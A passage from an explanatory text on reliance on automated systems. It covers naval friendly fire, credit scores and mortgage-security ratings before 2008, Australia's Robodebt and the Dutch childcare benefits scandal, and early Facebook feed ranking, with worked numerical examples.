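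### Friendly fire in the Red Sea and Kuwait

On the night of 21 December 2024, GMT, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One hit a jet whose crew had already ejected, and the other passed just behind its target. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). Earlier that night, its strike group had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

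U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The inquiry's public findings, released in December 2025, do not blame automation, but the details in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) show that the crew depended on machines. The ship's IFF and the data link that shared aircraft positions had been failing for weeks, yet the crew believed both were working. They also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system had tagged the two jets as "unknown". After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, so the public record does not show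 whether the software's settings contributed.

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026 during fighting with Iran, and all six crew members survived. According to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that it was investigating. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired the missiles after the jets appeared on local radar. If that is right, a pilot or controller made the mistake, and no automatic battery fired.

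## Credit scores and rating models before the 2008 crisis

By 2006, American mortgage lenders and the investors who bought their loans relied on numbers that few of them could have recalculated. Lenders used a credit score, which ranks borrowers by how likely they are to miss payments. Investors used the grade that a rating agency gave to a security backed by thousands of loans. Both groups had more time for checks than Patriot crews, who had about a minute to check a computer's classification. Lenders had days to check a loan application, and investors had longer.

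### A score for every borrower

The company Fair Isaac had sold lenders custom scoring systems since the late 1950s. In 1989 it introduced a general-purpose score, now called FICO, calculated from the files of credit bureaus, which record how people repay their debts. The sociologist Martha Poon (2009) reports in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* that Fair Isaac arranged for all three big American bureaus to sell similar scores on one scale from 300 to 850. The score leaves out income and occupation, which the bureaus would have found too costly to keep up to date.

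Mortgage lenders adopted scores later than credit card companies did. Their underwriters, who judged whether a loan was safe, applied fixed limits to figures such as the monthly payment as a share of income, and used their own judgement in marginal cases. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen point out in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that mortgage defaults are rare, so an individual underwriter rarely saw enough of them to learn which weaknesses mattered. Some firms first wrote programs that copied underwriters' reasoning. Others fitted statistical models to large sets of past loans, and found that credit scores improved their predictions considerably while the payment-to-income ratio added little. In a 1996 example quoted in the paper, Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year, wanted a house whose mortgage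 payments would take nearly 45% of her income. Many lenders would have refused her, but an automated system led to approval in three days.

The change spread through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and securitise them, meaning they bundle the loans and sell investors securities backed by the borrowers' payments. Freddie Mac released its underwriting program, Loan Prospector, in February 1995, and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter soon followed. By 2002 about two-thirds of home mortgages went through these two systems or lenders' own systems, according to the 2006 blog post *Automated Underwriting*.

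There was good evidence for statistical scoring. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with scores below 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660. John Straka, who directed consumer modelling there, wrote in 2000 that programs copying human underwriters had largely lost out to statistical ones, because only the statistical programs modelled the likelihood of default. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* reports that, in a direct comparison, the automated system was more predictive and less discriminatory than traditional processing. Freddie Mac had an interest in its own product, but Foote and colleagues, who work at two Federal Reserve banks, also conclude that scores improved prediction. All this evidence came from years without a steep national fall in house prices.

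### How advice at 620 became a rule

In July 1995 Freddie Mac sent lenders a letter on how to use credit scores. Bubb and Kaufman quote the letter's three levels of review in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (a 2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2014).

| FICO score | What Freddie Mac asked the lender to do |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | A basic review |
| 620 to 660 | A comprehensive review of the whole credit history |
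| Below 620 | A particularly detailed review, treating the score as a strong warning unless special circumstances explained it |

The cut-offs were advice about where underwriters should spend their time. Fannie Mae adopted similar ones and stated in 1997 that it had no minimum score, so an underwriter could approve a borrower who scored below 620 if other facts made up for it.

Several later steps made the advice on credit scores more binding. Lenders that sold loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to follow the two companies' guidelines by contract. The underwriting programs calculated risk as a smooth function of the score, but they also had overriding rules for certain groups, including borrowers below 620. An applicant at 620 was therefore noticeably more likely to get automatic approval than a nearly identical applicant at 619, whom the program would refer to a human underwriter.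 The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) then built FICO scores into LEVELS, its software for rating mortgage securities, and used the scores when it checked other firms' underwriting programs. In 1998, half of prime loans and 30% of riskier ones had a score in their underwriting data, and by 2003 virtually all did. Meanwhile, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept reminding lenders that 620 was not an absolute threshold.

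Poon argues that this shared scale made large-scale subprime lending (lending to borrowers with weak credit) possible. Lenders had previously sorted applicants into acceptable and unacceptable, a practice she calls control by screening. Under what she calls control by risk, a lender can offer a loan to almost anyone at an interest rate that matches the score. Investors will buy such loans only if they can compare them, which was difficult when one lender's A-minus could be another's B. Once everyone used FICO, private firms could bundle subprime loans without Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Freddie Mac had wanted a tool for keeping bad loans out, but had helped to create a market for them. Subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005, according to figures in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007).

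Her account better explains how the market could exist than why it grew so fast after 2000. Foote and colleagues find that automated underwriting loosened the link between income and mortgage size in the 1990s, before the boom. During the boom of the 2000s, the average new mortgage grew at every income level, which they attribute to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. Regulation may have mattered too. Bhide (2017) argues that US rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on scores, and that such policies explain much of the gap between American and European securitisation.

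### Borrowers at 619 and 621

In a 2010 paper, Keys and colleagues used a credit score cutoff of 620 to test whether lenders grew careless about loans they expected to sell. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky. If investors preferred loans above the cutoff, lenders could sell those loans more easily and had less reason to investigate the borrowers. A sudden rise in defaults just above 620 would then measure the effect of easier sales.

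Keys and colleagues studied records of more than a million securitised home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006. They concentrated on low-documentation loans, where careful questioning could make a difference because borrowers supplied little proof of income. More than twice as many of these loans appeared just above a score of 620 as just below. Borrowers above the line defaulted more within two years, despite their slightly better scores. The gap was 10–25% of the average default rate of 5%, or roughly half a percentage point to one point. Loans with full documentation had a similar line at 600, where the number of loans also doubled, but defaults did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as support, since a lender with complete paperwork has less left to find out.

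Bubb and Kaufman replied that the gap would have appeared even if lenders had kept every loan. They traced the line to Freddie Mac's letter and the underwriting programs, which had directed lenders to check borrowers below 620 more closely. A simple model explains why a line like this makes sense for a lender. Suppose a further check costs $c$ per dollar lent and detects a future defaulter with probability $s$. If a share $x$ of the borrowers at some score will repay, and the rest will pay nothing, the check is worth its cost only when

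$$(1-x)\,s > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x < 1 - \frac{c}{s}$$

Suppose a check costs a lender 1 cent per dollar lent and catches a fifth of defaulters. The check is then worth making only below the credit score at which 95% of borrowers repay. Just above that score, the lender checks nobody, and 5% default. Just below it, the lender turns away a fifth of the defaulters, and about 4% of the remaining borrowers default. The default rate is therefore nearly a quarter higher just above the cutoff, about the size of the jump that Keys and colleagues found, even though no lender in the example has sold a loan.

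The data also supported Bubb and Kaufman on a crucial point, whether lenders sold a larger share of loans at the cut-offs. Keys and colleagues had data only on securitised loans, so they could not test this. Bubb and Kaufman had data on both securitised and unsecuritised loans, and found that lending and defaults jumped at scores of 620 and 660 but the share sold did not. The cut-offs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for securitised loans had closed. Keys and colleagues objected that the analysis combined two markets, one served by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one by private buyers. But the markets overlapped, since 18% of the loans in Bubb and Kaufman's main sample for 2003–2007 had belonged to both kinds of owner at different times.

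Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, also used data on bank-held loans and still found an effect, but only for low-documentation subprime loans. Bubb and Kaufman think that even this comparison is biased, because the amount of paperwork a lender demands is part of how carefully it checks. The jump at 620 is poor evidence that selling loans caused careless lending, though the claim may be true. Both sides accept that lenders looked less closely at borrowers just above 620, so a good enough score replaced some human checking, whoever ended up owning the loan.

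### Ratings that regulators wrote into law

Investors in these loans also relied on credit ratings. The agencies S&P, Moody's and Fitch grade bonds by how likely they are to be repaid, from triple-A downwards. A rating is formally an opinion, so it would count as advice on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Ratings gained authority because regulators and investors attached consequences to them. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings to set how much capital brokers must hold. Under rules that took effect in 2002, an American bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 for $100 of triple-A securities backed by the same kind of mortgage. Many pension funds also told their managers to buy nothing below a certain grade.

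A downgrade could therefore force a bank to find more capital or a fund to sell the bond, whatever their own staff thought of it. Like the selling formulas of 1987, the rules applied to many institutions at once.

### Two bonds and a senior claim

Issuers could make triple-A securities from risky loans by dividing the payments into layers, called tranches, and paying the senior layer first. In the simplest case, there are two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with probability 10%, nothing. A senior investor receives the first dollar paid and a junior investor receives the second, so the senior investor loses money only if both bonds default. The finance scholars Coval, Jurek and Stafford used an example of this kind in 2009 to explain what had gone wrong.

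If $p$ is the chance that each bond defaults and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two defaults, the chance that both default is

$$P_{\text{both}} = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Senior investor loses | Junior investor loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 16.75% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% | 10% |

Each row has the same total expected loss, 20 cents. Correlation only changes how that loss is divided between the investors, so a modeller can predict the average default rate perfectly and still misjudge the senior claim's expected loss by a factor of ten.

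Banks repeated the process by pooling the lower tranches of many mortgage securities into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), dividing its payments into new tranches, and getting triple-A ratings for most of it. If two junior claims from separate pairs of bonds are independent, a new senior claim on them loses only 3.6% of the time ($0.19^2$). If all four bonds default together, it again loses 10% of the time.

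### Why the models understated correlation

Modellers estimated correlation mostly from years when house prices were rising. Defaults in those years look almost independent because they come from private misfortunes such as illness or divorce. Suppose each of the two bonds defaults 5% of the time in nine periods out of ten, and 55% of the time in the tenth, when house prices fall across the country. Within each kind of period, the defaults are independent. The average default rate is then 10%, and the senior investor loses 3.25% of the time, as in the middle row of the table. A modeller who had seen only the good periods would estimate a default rate of 5%, no correlation, and a senior loss 0.25% of the time. That loss estimate is one-thirteenth of the true rate, and more data from good periods would not correct it.

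House prices had not fallen steeply nationwide since the 1930s, when nobody kept loan records of the kind the models needed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's never gave more weight to a possible fall even as prices rose to unprecedented levels. The agencies had hardly any default history for CDOs, so they relied on past rating changes and their analysts' judgement.

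Changes in lending had also made borrowers more alike. Many subprime loans had a low interest rate for two years and a higher one afterwards, so borrowers planned to refinance before the rate rose. They could do this while their houses gained value, but when prices stopped rising, many lost the option at once. Automated underwriting may have contributed. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, find that by spreading common credit standards among lenders, these systems made credit and house prices in different places move together more. If so, automated underwriting increased the correlation that the rating models understated. The rating models also estimated the risk of a borrower with a credit score of 640 from loans that somebody had examined with some care, then applied that estimate to loans that had received less scrutiny.

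### How the top ratings fared

Moody's gave triple-A ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. A Senate investigation reported the same year that 93% of the triple-A subprime securities issued in 2006 had fallen to junk status, meaning below investment grade.

A downgrade is a forecast of losses, and many of these forecasts were too pessimistic. Ospina and Uhlig tracked privately issued mortgage securities to the end of 2013 and found that those rated triple-A had lost 2.3% on average, with the subprime ones among them doing particularly well. Most senior layers had enough protection in the end, partly because governments and central banks supported the economy. CDOs did much worse. Economists at the Philadelphia Federal Reserve estimated in 2011 that losses on CDOs made from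 such securities would reach about 65% of their original value. This pattern fits the correlation explanation, since CDOs depended on assumptions about correlation twice, once in the underlying securities and again in the CDOs themselves.

### Did people bend the models?

The firms that issued securities chose which agency would rate them and paid the fee, so an agency with strict standards could lose the business. One S&P analyst wrote to a colleague in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's ratings of mortgage securities until 2005, told Congress that the company had developed a better model from far more loans but had not put it into use. In 2001, a senior colleague had called his request for data on the individual loans behind a CDO "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE". S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the Justice Department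 and several states that it had inflated ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle similar claims.

Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency frequently made the triple-A layer larger than its main model allowed. The adjustments were biggest where the model allowed the smallest triple-A layers, and the CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. So when analysts overruled the software, they made the ratings less accurate on average.

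This evidence shows that the agencies did not simply trust their computers too much. But even honest use of the models would not have produced sound ratings, because the inputs were also wrong. Moody's had no model designed for subprime securities until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 of them. Fees help to explain why agencies were slow to replace models that produced convenient results, and the lack of data on falling house prices made those results easy to defend. The investors and regulators who relied on the ratings could see neither the adjustments nor the assumptions, so it made little difference to them which was at fault.

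### Warnings before 2007

Several people had warned of the danger publicly. In January 2005 a committee of central banks warned that ratings of tranched securities depended heavily on models and could not capture their risks the way ratings of ordinary company bonds did. Later that year the economist Raghuram Rajan told central bankers that new financial products were encouraging managers to take hidden risks of rare, severe losses. David Li, whose formula for correlated defaults was popular among CDO modellers, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005 that the most dangerous part was "when people believe everything coming out of it". Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had been urging closer supervision of subprime lenders since about 2000.

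None of them could change a rating or a capital rule. The investors who could have refused to buy triple-A mortgage securities would have had to give up the higher interest those securities paid, in order to protect themselves from an event that nobody had recently seen.

### Scores and ratings since the crisis

In 2010 Congress told US regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, and American banks now use a formula to work out how much capital to hold against securitised loans. Insurance regulators still rely on ratings for most bonds, many investment mandates require a minimum rating, and issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them.

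Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no minimum credit score until 2008. Fannie Mae then adopted one, which it later set at 620. In November 2025 it dropped that minimum for loans assessed by its own software, but it still requires a score. For decades that had to be a FICO score, but in 2026 the two companies began to accept VantageScore 4.0, a rival created by the three credit bureaus. About 50 lenders took part in a pilot before the companies' regulator, Bill Pulte, opened it to all approved lenders on 3 September (The Mortgage Reports, *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender*). VantageScore says its model accounted for about 9% of the mortgages that the two companies securitised between May and August (Inman, *NAR praises FHFA move on VantageScore 4.0 credit scoring*, 2026). VantageScore 4.0 can use rent and utility payments, which gives some people with short credit histories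 a score for the first time. A newer FICO model, 10T, was still awaiting approval at both companies in late September (Sinnock, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*, 2026). Lenders may be slow to switch, and a 44-year veteran of the industry expects VantageScore to take a long time to become standard (Once, *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*, 2026).

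Competition between credit scores could lower prices, but it also lets lenders choose the score by which others judge their loans, much as issuers of securities chose their rating agency. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for buyers with small deposits, will accept new scores from January 2027 with a partial safeguard. According to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*, the lowest score counts if a lender submits several, but lenders are allowed to submit just one. Applicants who score below 620 and have high debts relative to income will still go to a human underwriter. Lenders may struggle to find underwriters with the necessary skill, since National Mortgage News' *Improving underwriting will mean making inclusive automated models* reports that many younger ones have only worked with automated systems.

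## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Mortgage applicants turned down by one lender's software could try another lender, but people on welfare deal with a single agency, which can also demand back money it has already paid. In the 2010s, Australia and the Netherlands both automated part of their search for overpayments. Australia later had to refund about 381,000 people, and the Dutch state has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims.

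### Data matching with an officer in between

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office receives annual totals from employers. For years the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two sets of records by computer.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced what happened to that process. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the overview of its report. At first a mismatch only prompted a manual review, and officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to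 give more exact payment details. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

In early 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years, more than 14 times as many as its officers would have reviewed for those years. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The savings depended on processing the mismatches without the officers. Recipients would get a letter with the employer's figure and go online to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software would spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights, calculate a debt and usually add a 10% penalty.

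Staff first applied the new rule by hand in 2015, so the department had already stopped asking employers when it automated the rest. The online version, which became known as Robodebt, went into full use in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as officers had once reviewed in a year. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

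### How averaging created debts

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software assigns her

$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = \text{A\$}1{,}000$$

in every fortnight. To see what this does to her benefit, take a simplified rule that pays A$540 a fortnight and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

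| Per fortnight | In work | Out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$540 |
| Benefit the software allows | None, as she had not claimed | A$90 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The recipient reported her income correctly and received exactly what the law allowed. But the software calculates a debt of A$5,850 (13 × A$450), and the penalty raises it to A$6,435.

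The error does not cancel out over the year. Averaging assigns her too little income for the months she worked, but she was not claiming benefits then, so the department owes her nothing for those months. For someone on benefits all year whose earnings moved between, say, A$300 and A$500 a fortnight, the errors would cancel if the software credited the fortnights in which it had assigned too little. Averaging would also have been harmless if the woman's employer had reported the exact half-year she worked. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the tax year, and many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

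The law required the department to use actual fortnightly income so that people would get help in the weeks when they needed it. Officers had previously averaged income in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result was accurate. The new software averaged income whenever better information was missing. By 27 January 2017, it had produced debts using averaged income for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

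### Recipients as the only check

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by requiring welfare recipients to show that they did not owe money, when previously the department had to show that they did. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in which the computer gives a person time to object before it acts, except that under Robodebt the person who had to object was the recipient being billed.

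Recipients were badly placed for that job at every step of the takeover inequality. Many did not notice the problem because the letters went to addresses or online accounts that former recipients had stopped using. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Others noticed but had trouble understanding the problem. Some confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. Correcting it could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed. The department had also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

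After public complaints in early 2017, the department hired large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. This restored human contact, but the software could still raise a debt from an average without the old check, and averaging continued for almost three more years.

### The warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation, and he agreed that officials should work on it. The proposal that reached the cabinet in March did not mention averaging and falsely assured ministers that the way the government assessed income would not change. Boeing had similarly presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. In both cases, describing something new as something that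 already existed meant that decision-makers had no occasion to consider it afresh.

After the letters went out, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister for human services in December 2016 to explain how averaging caused errors. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, published a warning about it in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also asked whether averaging was lawful. Officials at Social Services falsely answered that the plan had changed since the 2014 advice, and in his April 2017 report the Ombudsman accepted that the system followed the law. Ministers then cited the report against their critics.

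Tribunal members repeatedly cancelled debts, ruling that an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services disagreed but did not ask a higher level of the tribunal to settle the point. It corrected the individual cases and kept averaging other people's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. A law firm's draft advice in August 2018 reached the same conclusion as the tribunal members, but officials never had it finalised. The tribunal members and the law firm were right, but neither could make the department apply their conclusion to everyone else.

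Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. A ruling against the department would have been binding, so it sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The opinion, given in September, was that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on them in November.

### Refunds and findings against officials

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel another A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt had "traumatised" people on the chance that they owed money. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the commission linked at least three known suicides to the scheme.

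Evidence from the inquiry led the victims to reopen their class action, which they had settled in 2020 for A$112 million. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported the settlement's approval in June 2026. By then Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, while the whole package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. About 125,000 people are due payments, which legislation planned since then would exempt from tax and income tests (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

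Holding individuals responsible took longer. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the commission reconsidered. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison, by then a former prime minister.

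### How a €200 gap became a €10,000 debt

The Dutch scandal also began with people repaying benefits, but the calculation was only a small part of it. The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount after the year ends. Parents pay the rest of their childcare bill. From 2005 the authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit for that year. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

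Take a family with childcare costs of €11,000, a benefit of €10,000 and a share of €1,000, of which the parents can document only €800. Under the all-or-nothing rule they owed the whole €10,000, 50 times the amount missing. If the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs they had met, they would have owed

$$10{,}000 \times \left(1 - \frac{10{,}800}{11{,}000}\right) \approx \text{€}182$$

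The authority often reclaimed several years of benefits at once, so a family could owe tens of thousands of euros. If officials classed the error as deliberate or grossly negligent, the family could not get an affordable payment plan. Parents lost jobs, homes and relationships.

Enforcement became harsher after 2013, when a fraud by Bulgarian gangs caused a political uproar. A special team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud and treated the parents who used them as suspects too. It stopped some families' payments before checking their individual files.

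### What the risk model did

The tax authority also used a risk classification model, described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), to choose which applications to check. The model learned from earlier cases, gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for manual review. The score ranked people by risk, as a credit score does, but the official got no indication of what had raised it.

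One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority investigated its use in 2020 and ruled that it was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had argued that it needed the information because a foreign applicant's right to benefits can depend on lawful residence. The regulator answered that officials could have checked residence directly. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of the second nationality of some 1.4 million people long after it should have deleted them. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

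Because officials were not told why a file had been flagged, they had to look for a problem themselves, and childcare paperwork gave them many chances to find a missing signature or receipt. They also could not disregard a bad reason for the flag, such as nationality, without knowing the model had used it. If the model learned from the errors that officials found, checking foreign families more often could have produced more recorded errors among them, which would have seemed to justify their higher scores.

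### The model's share of the harm

Amnesty put the algorithm near the centre of the scandal and called its use of nationality racial profiling. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, focused mostly on the all-or-nothing rule, the pursuit of whole groups of parents, and the failure of ministers, parliament and the courts to protect them. The government resigned over the report in January 2021. *Blind to People and Law*, the 2024 report of a broader parliamentary inquiry, covered anti-fraud policy across the welfare system. It criticised both discriminatory selection and harsh laws, and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

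These accounts partly answer different questions, one about which families suffered and the other about how badly. If $s$ is the chance that the authority checks a family, $e$ the chance that the check finds an error and $R$ the sum it then reclaims, the family's expected loss is

$$L = s\,e\,R$$

Suppose that 20% of checks find an error in every group, but that the model selects one family in ten from one group and one in five from another. With the figures from the childcare example, the expected losses are:

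| | Checked 10% of the time | Checked 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benefit reclaimed | €200 | €400 |
| Proportionate recovery | €4 | €7 |

Removing nationality from the model would have closed the gap between the columns, but families would still have faced ruin over small errors. Changing the recovery rule would have cut the losses by about 98%, though one group would still have been checked twice as often. The calculation leaves out the harm done by stopping payments during an investigation, which could cause an innocent parent to lose her childcare and then her job.

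The law and the model both help explain the scandal, but the law and its enforcement explain most of its severity. They could also do serious damage without the model, since many of the best-documented victims came under suspicion through their childminding agency. The government's totals do not show how each family was selected, so the share of victims the model selected is uncertain. The Council of State's change of course in 2019 suggests that the authority could have been more lenient under the same law, and that the harshness was partly a choice.

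### A formula that decided and a model that selected

Robodebt's averaging formula was crude enough for an outsider to explain in a newspaper-length article, yet it determined whether a person owed money and how much. The Dutch model was more sophisticated but had less formal authority, because an official still examined each file. In Australia, officers no longer asked employers for exact dates, a check that would probably have prevented the false debt in the example above. In the Netherlands, an official might have recognized that a parent had made an innocent €200 mistake, but the rule would still have required the family to repay €10,000.

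Both systems put the burden of proof on people with old or incomplete records and treated a mismatch as a sign of cheating. Some staff at both agencies objected. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, concluded in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. The Ombudsman criticised the same case that year, but lawyers, journalists and two persistent members of parliament had to establish the scale of the problem.

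Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of redress. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a Dutch government announcement, about 69,000 people applied and the state has recognised just over 43,000 as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld* puts the average at €40,400 and the total budget at €11.7 billion, which also has to cover debts, further damage and the cost of running the programme.

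Working out what each family lost has been much slower than reclaiming the benefits was. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed compensation for additional damage, such as the loss of a house, and 3,300 had received it. The foundation that handles most of these claims settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*.

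### Checks since the scandals

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published algorithms, and a body with the power to audit such decisions. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging had influenced one of the 2018 decisions, has since argued in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such systems. Robodebt supports his concern, because the scheme continued even though individual recipients could already win at the tribunal.

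The Dutch tax authority went to the opposite extreme and halted intensive supervision of benefits in 2020, then began restarting it in phases in 2025. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that the government cannot say how much it loses to fraud and error. Benefits still depend on income that people must estimate in advance, and the state made 576,000 large recoveries in 2024. The government plans to pay childcare providers directly, so parents would no longer receive advances they might have to return.

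## Feed ranking and the distribution of news

Robodebt's software took over a job that officers had done by hand, but no employee had ever done the work of Facebook's ranking software, which sorts posts into a separate order for each user. The people who lost control were editors at newspapers and broadcasters. They had long held editorial authority, which here means deciding what most readers see first. Editors still choose the lead story on their own front pages, but many readers now find news elsewhere.

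The best recent measure of this change is the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, an online survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette reports that in the 2026 edition, 54% of respondents got news from social and video platforms, which overtook publishers for the first time. The survey misses people who are rarely online, and many respondents use several sources.

### From a list of updates to a formula

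Until September 2006, Facebook users visited their friends' profiles one by one to see what was new. The News Feed then collected these updates on one page. Some users were so angry that they called the product manager, Ruchi Sanghvi, the devil, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016). In 2009 Facebook introduced an algorithm to decide the order of the updates.

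Facebook's engineers showed developers the basic formula, EdgeRank, in 2010. They called any interaction with a post, such as a like or a comment, an edge. A post's score for a particular reader was a sum over all its edges:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{e} u_e\, w_e\, d_e$$

$u_e$ is affinity, or how close the reader is to the person who made the edge, $w_e$ is the weight for that type of edge, and $d_e$ is a time-decay factor that shrinks as the edge ages. According to The Next Web (2011), only insiders knew exactly how the algorithm worked, so the numbers in this example are invented.

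Suppose a local newspaper's report on a new bus timetable has 60 likes and 2 comments, and a column attacking cyclists has 12 likes and 10 comments. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 4. The reader's affinity with everyone involved is 0.5. The decay is 0.8 for the bus report and 0.5 for the column, which is older. The scores are

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times (60 + 2 \times 4) = 27.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (12 + 10 \times 4) = 13$$

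so the reader sees the bus report first.

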